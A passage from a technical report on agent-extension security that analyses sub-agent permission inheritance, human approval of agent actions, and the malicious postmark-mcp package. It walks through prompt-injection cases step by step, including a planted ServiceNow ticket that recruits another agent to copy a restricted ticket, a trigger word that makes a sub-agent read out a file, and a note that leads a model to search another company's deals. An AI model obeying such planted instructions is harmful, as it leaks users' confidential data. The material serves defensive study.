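*When Context Gets Root* follows one piece of text through one hand-off. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, model the whole tree of agents that a main agent can create. They call an agent that starts another its parent, and the new one its child. Each agent has a role, a set of tools, some memory, and powers such as starting or stopping other agents. A secure system has to meet three conditions:

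```
memory(child)  ⊆  the part of memory(parent) meant for it
tools(child)   ⊆  the tools its role needs
a may stop b   only if a is b's parent or the main agent
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The first condition holds whether a child receives all of its parent's memory, a selected part, or none.

In the model, if the main agent has read a hostile instruction and the host then copies each parent's full memory into its children, every child and all of their descendants receive the instruction. Deleting it from the main agent's memory afterwards doesn't remove it from existing sub-agents, because they work from earlier copies. Similarly, if the account manager tells the main agent to disregard an email, a sub-agent that is already working may never receive that correction.

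Cai and colleagues found violations of all three conditions in OpenClaw. In one test, they told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then started a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. The sub-agent had no instructions about the file, but read it out when it saw the word. In another test, a sub-agent that reported Bitcoin prices stopped a second sub-agent when asked to, although the two were equals.

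These demonstrations have no success rates, and the researchers had enabled command-line access to give the agents more abilities. They repeated the tests with models from five other vendors and saw the same behaviour, which supports their view that the flaw is in the host. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, were harder to exploit. Their sub-agents do a single task and start from a prompt for their role instead of a copy of the parent's memory, so hostile text reaches them only if the parent includes it.

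A fresh context is a partial barrier. It protects the sub-agent from everything the main agent has read except what the main agent passes on, and in the tests by He and colleagues, the main agents included hostile text in the tasks they delegated.

### Applying the narrowing rule to the research sub-agent

Cai and colleagues propose a registry that checks every tool call against a list fixed when the child starts. The list contains only what the child's role requires, and a parent can't grant anything it doesn't have itself. A child's permissions should therefore be no wider than its parent's and no wider than its task:

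```
permissions(child)  ⊆  permissions(parent) ∩ permissions(task)
```

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must appear in both sets. The rule gives the following result for the sales plugin:

| Tool | Main agent has it | Research needs it | Sub-agent should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find accounts and read notes | Yes | No | No |
| Update deals | Yes | No | No |
| Search, read and send mail | Yes | No | No |
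| Search the web and open pages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Claude Code, one line in the sub-agent's definition is enough to enforce this:

```
---
name: web-research
description: Finds recent public news about a company
tools: WebSearch, WebFetch
---
```

The `tools` line replaces the inherited list, so the sub-agent loses access to the connectors. The line limits which tools the sub-agent can call, but not what each tool can do. If the company let the sub-agent use the customer-database connector, the sub-agent would share the main agent's connection and therefore have the same OAuth scopes.

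The rule can conflict with a sensible design. The company might want to remove web access from the main agent so that hostile pages never enter the context that contains the mailbox. The research sub-agent would then have a tool that its parent lacks, which the rule forbids. Claude Code allows this in principle, because a sub-agent's definition can give it connectors that the main conversation doesn't have, but for security reasons it ignores that setting for sub-agents that come from plugins.

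The parent's half is meant to stop an agent from gaining access by creating a child. The exception is reasonable because an administrator, not the agent, writes the definition in advance. But it still gives the main agent indirect access to the web. If the task message contains details of Harrow Freight's contract, the sub-agent may put them into a search query. The company should count the sub-agent's tools among the ways data can leave the main agent, and have the host limit the task message to a company name and a question type.

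### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT problems and other internal requests. Its AI product, Now Assist, has agents that can find each other and share work. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how its researcher Aaron Costello used this feature to read a confidential ticket:

1. A user with few rights files a support ticket with instructions in its description. This user can't open other people's tickets.
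2. An administrator asks an agent to categorise the new ticket.
3. The agent reads the description. It can't carry out the instructions itself, so the system looks for an agent that can.
4. A record-management agent reads a restricted ticket and copies its contents into the attacker's ticket.
5. The attacker opens their own ticket and reads the copy.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email records out.

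Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who started the task, so TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* is slightly misleading when it describes the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. Both agents in the test acted as the administrator. The second agent added tools for changing records, and the attacker gained the administrator's access without logging in as an administrator.

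Three default settings made the recruitment possible: the default model supported it, agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to the others. According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks.

Only the part of the narrowing rule about the task reliably identifies what went wrong, because categorising a ticket never requires copying another one. The part about the parent gives an answer that depends on what counts as the parent. If it is the agent that categorises tickets, the rule seems to forbid the hand-off, because the record-management agent has wider tools. But in Now Assist, a central engine assigns the work. If that engine is the parent, its reach includes every agent on the team, and the hand-off complies with this part of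 the rule.

AppOmni recommends putting agents in a separate team for each kind of task, which applies the same principle. It also recommends that a person confirm each use of tools that change records or send email. ServiceNow lets administrators restrict who can discover or invoke an agent, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT. If the restriction applies to people, it wouldn't have helped here, because the administrator was entitled to use both agents.

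The case is a demonstration on a test system, and the index lists it as risk research, not as an incident. On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) also announced a product to counter such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem. The finding is still credible because ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour is intended. AppOmni gave no success rate, so the case does not show how often the attack works.

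### Whose report the main agent believes

When several sub-agents are available, the main agent also has to choose which one gets the work and which answer to act on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) examines how a sub-agent's apparent identity affects these choices. Its benchmark, TrustFork, gives a main agent four sub-agents, one of which has a harmful or careless goal. The main agent sees a label for each, such as its model, its price tier, or whether it belongs to the same model family as the main agent. Some labels are false. The results cover 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of model and host.

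In one run, a tool for freeing disk space used a script that deleted every cache folder. The main agent gave the job to a sub-agent falsely labelled as a member of its own family. The real family member only inspected the script, and another sub-agent checked the work after the deletion.

The main agent obtained the risky sub-agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and in 74.6% with reversed labels. The labels may not be the only cause. In the paired examples printed in the paper, the set of models behind the labels also changed, and different models may have attracted different amounts of work.

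Across the 16 systems, the main agent still acted on the risky answer in an average of 72.0% of cases where another sub-agent had contradicted it, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. This headline figure seems to describe a small subset of the runs, because the researchers counted only 760 in which the risky sub-agent kept its influence after a contradiction. More often, no sub-agent contradicted the risky answer. Even when the main agent consulted all four sub-agents, nothing contradicted any of the answers in 48.8% of tasks.

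Getting more opinions helped less than one might expect. When the main agent consulted all four and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one main model, MiniMax-M3, in three hosts:

- Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements. But two of the four that got worse were the final harm done, which rose slightly in two hosts.
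- Certifying the labels as genuine increased the final harm in all three hosts. The researchers' explanation is that certification makes a label more persuasive without making the advice any safer.
- Forcing a check before any change helped in two hosts on most measures. In OpenClaw, where few safer answers reached the main agent, it made six of eight measures worse.

Another language model scored the runs, though its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96. The study didn't include any Claude models.

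The sales plugin has only one sub-agent, so its main agent has little to choose between. The risk of a wrong choice grows as the company installs plugins from different authors, each of whom writes the description that the main agent uses to assign work. The risk is greater still with agents at other organisations, which can publish their identity and abilities through discovery protocols. Mao and colleagues cite research in which forged descriptions diverted work to the wrong agent.

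### When a sub-agent keeps hostile text out

Delegation can also reduce risk. A research sub-agent keeps the web pages it opens out of the context that contains the user's emails and customer records, and only its report enters that context. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that the real value of a sub-agent is what it keeps out of the main agent's context. Garg is concerned with the quality of the main agent's work and bases the argument on one incident, but keeping material out of that context also helps with security.

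A fixed output format makes the barrier stronger. In an example from Anthropic, sub-agents return their findings as structured data instead of prose. For the sales plugin, the host could accept only a report like this one:

```
{"company": "Harrow Freight",
 "employees": 240,
 "insolvent": false,
 "latest_news": "2026-11-12",
 "summary": "Opened a second depot in October."}
```

A hostile page can make the first four fields wrong, but it can't fit an instruction into a number, a date or a yes-or-no answer. The company's name could contain an instruction, so the host should fill it in from the original request. The summary is the weak point, because it can contain any sentence the attacker wants the main agent to read. Removing it gives the best protection, but the account manager then loses most of what they wanted to know.

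The isolation holds if the following conditions are met:

- The sub-agent has no private data, whether from its tools or from the task message.
- It can't change anything or start an agent that can.
- The host, not a model, rejects any report that doesn't match the format.
- The main agent doesn't open the original pages to check the report.
- A false value can't trigger a harmful action by itself.

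The last condition is easy to overlook. If the main agent automatically closes deals with insolvent companies, a single incorrect "true" is enough to do damage, even if the page contains no instructions.

A fork fails the first condition because it starts with the whole conversation. An ordinary sub-agent that returns free text meets only some of the conditions, but it still reduces the amount of hostile text that reaches the main agent. An attacker has to write something that survives the sub-agent's summary, which is possible but harder than writing something the main agent will read in full.

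### An accurate summary with a harmful recommendation

Suppose the research sub-agent can only search the web and open pages. It finds a page where Harrow Freight asks new suppliers to name three comparable customers and the rates those customers pay. The sub-agent describes the page correctly in its report and recommends including this information in the first email. The main agent looks up three customers in the database and adds their rates to the draft.

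The sub-agent worked as intended. It had no access to the rates, invented nothing and sent nothing. The recommendation is harmful because the sales company has promised its customers confidentiality, and the sub-agent did not have that information. "Read-only" describes the sub-agent's own tools, but the main agent that reads its report can open the customer database and send mail.

If an attacker had built the page, the report would describe it just as accurately, and a reviewer who compared the two would find no error. Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates the host's messages or mentions permission settings, but the scan doesn't check whether advice is harmful. The host also adds a header stating that instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. The header is correct, but the account manager asked the main agent to use the research, so the agent can't simply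 ignore the advice.

A better format would separate findings from recommendations and give the source of each. Banning recommendations would be too strict, since it would also exclude "mention the new depot". The main agent could use the findings freely, but act on a recommendation only if it falls within the task the account manager set. She asked for an introductory email, which could reasonably mention a depot. Disclosing other customers' rates falls outside that task, so the main agent should leave them out of the draft and show her the request with a link to the page.

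The timing matters because nobody can recall an email once it has gone to another company. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the main agent corrected course before its first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. If the account manager sees the request before anything is sent, she can offer references without rates, or ring Harrow Freight to ask whether the page is real.

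## What approval covers and what can change afterwards

When the account manager checks an email before it goes out, she gives the last of several approvals. Earlier approvals may come from other people and cover different things.

### Four kinds of approval

| | Admitting a plugin | Installing it | Granting account access | Allowing one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An administrator | The employee | The employee | The employee |
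| What they can examine | The publisher and the files | The list of components | The scopes on the consent page | The tool and, in some hosts, its inputs |
| What it permits | Installation by staff | Use of the plugin's instructions and code | Calls with the employee's token | One call |
| When it ends | When the administrator withdraws it | When the employee removes the plugin | When the token expires or someone revokes it | After the call |

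None of these approvals includes the others. An administrator who allows the sales plugin hasn't approved any particular email, and an employee who signs in to her mailbox hasn't checked the plugin's files.

Products sometimes merge separate approvals. Anthropic lets administrators make a plugin compulsory, so that it installs automatically and employees can't remove it. Many hosts also offer an "always allow" button, which turns approval of one action into a standing permission. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who always allows a file-search tool so that the assistant can find prices in a sales folder. The same permission later lets the tool search the user's whole home directory, because it covers the tool whatever its inputs.

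People often argue that extensions are safe because a person approves what they do. This is true only if four premises hold:

1. The person sees what will happen.
2. The person understands it.
3. The host asks rarely enough for the person to pay attention.
4. What the person approved stays the same.

### What the prompt shows

Assistants sometimes act without asking for approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial assistants in May and June 2026. They set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking.

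Automatic review has since become more common. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. A company that relies on employees to approve its assistant's emails therefore has to check that the assistant still asks for approval.

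When an approval prompt does appear, it usually covers only the next call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals from a set of invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the assistant to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

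The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, and in six of them the request broke the user's original restriction.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
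| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of the summary over the log is less certain, since the adjusted difference could range from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. The summary also depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from, and in a separate test this software detected 89.2% of violations.

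A reviewer may also not see everything that the model reads.

### Whether people understand it

An approval prompt can be complete but still uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but the user would have had to read the script to know what it did.

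People judge approval requests better when the prompt describes the consequence in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Among the 34 participants who had to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. They evidently distinguished a harmless extra from a disclosure, although 35% let the assistant read private messages.

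It's much harder to notice that the assistant has been misled. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with a compromised assistant, such as choosing a job candidate when one CV contained a hidden note. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. Technical experts often did worse, which the paper attributes to their focusing on the assistant's process and neglecting its content. An account manager who reads a fluent draft to Harrow Freight has a similar problem, because the text doesn't show why the assistant included a particular fact.

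### What a 97% approval rate proves

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its programming tool. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. Both present the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many.

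The rate alone can't show this. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests they reject anyway:

```
approval rate = 1 − (h × c + (1 − h) × f)
```

When harmful requests are rare, a reviewer's approval rate hardly depends on the share of them the reviewer catches, which is the number that matters for safety. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who catches every harmful request and rejects 2.9% of the harmless ones approves 97.0% of all requests. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the harmful requests and rejects 3.0% of the harmless ones also approves 97.0%.

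Users reject about 3% of requests, so they don't all approve everything. If more than 3% of requests were harmful, users must have approved some of the harmful ones.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they review plans more closely than single commands. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of attention.

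Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of its 290 reports, and says users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent also depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent and how much time they have.

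*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. A user who switches off approval prompts may therefore still be paying attention.

### How often people catch a harmful request

Anthropic also measured attention more directly in a controlled study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding exercise. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

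Anthropic published this study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but it may also have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The other two experiments found much higher catch rates:

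| Study | Harmful requests per person | What people saw | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1, sometimes after more than 50 prompts | A command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45.0% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | A plain description of the action | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | A summary of the combined effect | 75.8% |

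The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but one likely reason is how often harmful requests appeared. Someone who sees a bad request every two or three prompts has reason to keep checking, whereas an account manager may approve hundreds of good emails before a bad one. Her work is closer to Anthropic's study in that respect, although a strange recipient is easier for her to recognise than a dangerous command.

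### Fewer prompts in better places

Many designers argue that people should get fewer approval requests and that each should matter more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model in which every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Beyond a certain point, more requests make the outcome less safe. This result comes from modelling, not from an experiment with people.

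At the median speeds in the study by Hossain and colleagues, 100 short prompts take about 27 minutes to read, while 20 prompts with a full summary take about 11. The prompt with a full summary is better but takes twice as long to read, so a company can realistically use it only if it reduces the number of prompts.

Yan's experiment is the main evidence against the reply that people would catch more of the actions that go too far if they were asked about fewer harmless ones. In one group, a model allowed eight harmless actions automatically and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by the group asked about every action.

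Another group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and the average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, and participants approved most of the rest when asked. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment can't establish that. Some participants joined later and went straight into this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

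Yan's results show only that people don't automatically read the remaining prompts more carefully when some are removed. They don't show that cutting 200 prompts to 20 would fail, because a day with 18 prompts is probably too short for much fatigue to develop.

When users are prompted also matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared a single check at the end of a task with checks at points chosen by a model of expected delays. Their 48 participants finished 13.54% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. The improvement came from adding prompts, and the study concerned ordinary mistakes, not attacks.

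Approvals with limits can also reduce repeated prompts. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* lets a user always allow one kind of call, such as emailing files from one folder to one customer, and asks again when a call goes beyond that limit. In 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed such a limit. Fifteen of the 16 people who tried it preferred it to ordinary prompts.

On balance, the reply is right about long sessions, but the company needs better prompts as well as fewer of them. For `/prospect-research`, the assistant could look up Harrow Freight without asking. Before sending the email, it would show every recipient, including blind copies, along with any attachments and the customer records used to write it. The calls that no person reviews then need another safeguard, such as an automatic reviewer or a sandbox that limits what an extension can reach.

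### How an approved extension can change

The fourth premise can fail even if the account manager reads every prompt carefully. The operator of a remote server can replace the program it runs at any time. The web address, the connector's name and her token stay the same, and she has nothing to install. The NSA warns that a server a company already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval, and that users often don't know it has changed. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attack required only a new tool description on the hostile server.

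Plugins can change too. Cowork users can turn on "Sync automatically" for a marketplace to get the latest plugins from its Git repository, and Cowork also checks for plugin updates. If the sales plugin's author rewrites the brand-voice skill, employees may get new instructions without making a new decision. Cowork warns users when an update would overwrite their own edits, but that warning isn't a review of the new version.

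A permission can also outlast the task it was meant for. Michael and Roesner found no way within Cowork to withdraw access to a folder once the user had granted it. New sessions started without the access, but old ones kept it when the user reopened them.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025 someone published an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark had nothing to do with it and had not yet published its own MCP server there. According to Koi, the publisher copied the code from Postmark's official GitHub project and later added one line.

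The first 15 or so versions worked normally. From version 1.0.16, the server sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to a domain linked to the package's developer. OSV's vulnerability database entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also says the theft began with that version. The copied emails could contain invoices, password resets and confidential documents.

The postmark-mcp package turned malicious within two days, although Koi presents the case as a warning about tools that earn trust for months first. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, but copies already installed kept running and would forward emails until someone removed them.

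The number of victims is unknown. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through it. At that rate, the package would get roughly 2,000 downloads in ten days on npm, and one user can download it several times.

Approving each email would not have stopped the theft. The tool had inputs for the recipient, the subject and the text, but none for a blind copy. The server added the extra address after it received the call, so an approval prompt could show every input accurately without revealing that address. An administrator had a better chance of preventing the theft at the first approval, by checking whether Postmark listed the package among its official tools.

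### What pinning a version fixes

Pinning means telling the host to use one exact version of a package:

```
unpinned:  npx some-mail-server          may run a newer version later
pinned:    npx some-mail-server@1.0.15   runs version 1.0.15
```

A company that had pinned `postmark-mcp` at 1.0.15 would have kept a version that did not secretly copy emails to an extra address. According to Snyk, that address was the only notable difference between 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, so a reviewer who compared the two would have had few changes to read.

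| What changes | Whether pinning helps |
|---|---|
| The author of a local server publishes a harmful version | Yes |
| The author of a plugin changes a skill | Yes, if the company installs from its own fixed copy |
| A package that the server depends on changes | Only if the company pins that package too |
| Nothing, because the pinned version was already harmful | No |
| The operator of a remote server replaces its program | No |

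Pinning also keeps out security fixes. A company that had pinned Anthropic's Git server to a version earlier than 2025.12.17 would still have the flaws fixed in that version. Somebody therefore has to review new versions and update the pinned one.

A waiting period takes less work to add. A rule against installing any version less than two weeks old would have kept out every version of `postmark-mcp`, because npm no longer offered the package after ten days. The rule works only if someone else finds the problem during those two weeks, and the company would need an exception for urgent fixes.

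### A server with the same description and a new use for the data

Suppose the account manager uses a remote server to turn contracts into PDFs. The company approved the server in January, when its tool description was "Converts a document to PDF". In March the operator starts keeping a copy of every document and selling a report on typical contract prices. The description hasn't changed and is still true.

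A host that compares descriptions and asks for approval again when they differ would find no differences. The prompt for each conversion is accurate, and the connector needs no new scope. All four approvals still appear to be in force.

The company approved sending the operator contracts to convert. Selling information from them is a different purpose, so the January approval doesn't cover it. If the operator's terms allowed this use from the start, the company may have legally agreed to it, but the account manager who clicked "allow" probably didn't know that.

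A new approval makes sense if the operator shares the data with someone new, keeps it for longer or uses it for another purpose. It should come from whoever admitted the server, because an employee in the middle of a task can't judge a change in data handling. Requiring a new approval for every change behind the description would go too far. For example, asking each customer about a switch to faster conversion software would only add to the fatigue.

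The company may never learn that it needs to ask. It can compare two versions of a local server's code and watch which addresses the program contacts, but with a remote server it sees only what it sends and what comes back. It could send the remote server a test contract containing an email address used nowhere else and wait for someone to write to it, but this wouldn't reveal an operator who only uses the contracts to calculate average prices.

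A contract with the operator can prohibit other uses and require notice of changes, but the company still has to trust the operator to comply. For confidential documents, it would be safer to run a pinned version of a converter on the company's own computers and block its network access, which it doesn't need to make a PDF.

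## Technical limits on extensions and how well they work

A PDF converter with no network access can't send a contract to anyone, even if its author is dishonest. This protection doesn't depend on an employee reading a prompt carefully or on the model detecting an attack.

### Two aims

Training, filters that check text before the model reads it, and checks on tool descriptions make the model less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text. Permissions, sandboxes and filters on outgoing data limit what the model can do when an attacker still misleads it.

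The two groups need different tests. Researchers measure the first by counting successful attacks, and the result depends on the model and the attacker. A company can often check the second directly. For example, if the mailbox connector has no tool for sending, an email can't make it send anything, however the email is worded.

Defences tested only on fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. Public competitions are a harder test because people can keep trying new ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. All the models were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so switching to another vendor's model may not help much.

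Later models resist attacks better. According to The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The remaining failures can look like helpful behaviour. The security vendor Reco planted a note in a customer record and asked Anthropic's Fable to draft a follow-up. The model searched for another company's deals, and its output gave the reason as keeping the user from interfering with an existing deal. The search alone leaked nothing, because the results stayed in the user's session. The second group of defences determines whether such a mistake becomes a leak.

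### How the main limits work

An allow-list names the servers, plugins or web domains that staff may use, and the host blocks all others. A private marketplace is a company's catalogue of reviewed plugins. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) recommends private registries because nobody reviews the code in the public MCP registry, where publishers only have to prove that they control a code repository or a web domain. Evoke Security's *Part 2* adds that administrators have to set allow-lists centrally, because otherwise each employee manages their own. An allow-list can keep out an impostor such as `postmark-mcp`, but it doesn't restrict what an approved server does with the data it receives.

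Per-tool permissions let the host block `send_email` and leave `search_mail` available, even if the user's token covers both. This stops the model from sending mail, but a malicious server could still use the token to send it, so the company also needs to keep the token's scopes narrow.

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, where a program can reach only the folders and network addresses someone has chosen for it. It is the main protection against flawed local servers and hostile scripts. It does little to stop leaks between connectors, because an agent connected to servers on both sides of a boundary creates a path across it, as Errico and colleagues point out about network isolation.

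Outbound filtering restricts where data can go and what it can contain. A destination filter permits only listed domains, but an attacker may have an account at a permitted service, such as a file-sharing site. A content filter, usually called data loss prevention (DLP), looks for patterns such as card numbers, so it will probably miss a customer's discount written out in a sentence.

A gateway can apply these rules to every call that passes through it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a monitor that can allow, suppress or change a call. The monitor keeps track of earlier calls, so its rules can depend on their order or number. It could, for example, ask the user to confirm a risky action even if the assistant had tried to approve it itself.

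Signed tool definitions address the server that changes its description after approval. The company, or a publisher it trusts, computes a short code from the approved text and signs it:

```
approved = sign(key, hash(name + description + input_schema))
```

The host repeats the calculation whenever it loads the tool and rejects any definition that doesn't match. Scanners can make a similar comparison without signatures. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences, lists MCP-Scan as a tool that checks definitions for such changes before use. A signature proves who approved the text and that it is unchanged, but doesn't verify the program behind it. The definition of `postmark-mcp` could have kept a valid signature while the program copied every email.

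### A proposed extension to MCP

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, argue that some weaknesses lie in the specification and that better servers can't remove them. They name three in the protocol's first version:

- Servers declare their own capabilities, and the client can't verify them.
- Through a feature called sampling, a server can ask the host's model to produce text. The host may present the server's prompt as if the user had written it.
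- The specification sets no boundary between servers, so a result from one can influence a call to another.

Researchers ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, connecting the same tools once through MCP and once through direct function calls. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the MCP figure includes sampling attacks, which succeeded 67.2% of the time and have no counterpart in the other group. In the other attacks, both methods put the same hostile text into the model's context, and the paper doesn't fully explain why that text should succeed more often when it arrives through MCP. The abstract also gives the increase as 23–41%, while the results show 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points.

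AttestMCP, a proposed extension, requires certificates for servers, authenticates each message, labels prompts that come from a server, and asks the user before data moves between servers. It cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message. Most of the attacks that still worked used text from legitimate sources, which certificates cannot prevent.

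The researchers also measured how separating the servers affects ordinary work:

| Data flow between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only with the user's approval | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| None | 8.7% | 61.8% |

According to the paper, AttestMCP uses the middle setting by default. But the 8.7% success rate the paper reports for attacks between servers under AttestMCP matches the strictest setting. The 12.4% figure may therefore come with about a third fewer completed tasks.

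Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that they assumed users would read every prompt carefully and that they didn't test attacks on the extension itself. Given these limits and the age of the models, the 12.4% figure is better as evidence that separating servers helps than as a forecast of what a company would see.

### How scoring rules and test data change a result

Filters that check text often have high reported detection rates. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter, CASCADE, to find out what its rates depended on. CASCADE uses fixed rules and a comparison with known attacks to decide whether to allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. An optional language model can review some of the doubtful cases. The researchers tested CASCADE on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious.

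A detection rate needs a yes or no for each text, so somebody has to decide how to count referrals. Without the optional reviewer, the same run produced these results:

| | Referrals count as detections | Only blocked texts count |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts detected | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 11.70% | 1.51% |

No buyer would get both 95% detection and 1.5% false alarms, although a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. CASCADE blocked only 51 texts and referred 68.5% of all the test texts to a person. A company would see a lower referral rate, because about 70% of the test texts were malicious. CASCADE referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts, or about 10%, which is closer to what a company with mostly harmless traffic could expect.

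The test data also made the task easier. About two-thirds of the records were texts inside one of five fixed frames, such as an imitation of a tool result. Four frames contained only malicious texts and the fifth only harmless ones. A rule that checked only the frame would have caught 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false alarms. On distinct texts with no frame, CASCADE detected 85.84% of the malicious ones and flagged 21.13% of the harmless ones.

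Some results came from faults in the software. The rule meant to block high-scoring texts blocked nothing after the first 48 texts. All later blocks came from a check designed for outgoing data, which the program was running on incoming text. That check blocked a question about resetting a forgotten password, apparently because of the word "password".

These findings are more credible because they count against the researchers' own product. Other defences have drawbacks that a headline rate may not show. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite one system that rejected between 2.35% and 29.41% of harmless servers, depending on the model, and another that reduced the share of tasks completed from 93.5% to 78.4%. They also found that the 5.5% rate of tool poisoning reported by Hasan and colleagues came from a random sample of 83 of the study's 1,899 servers, so it represents four or five servers.

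### CaMeL and its successors

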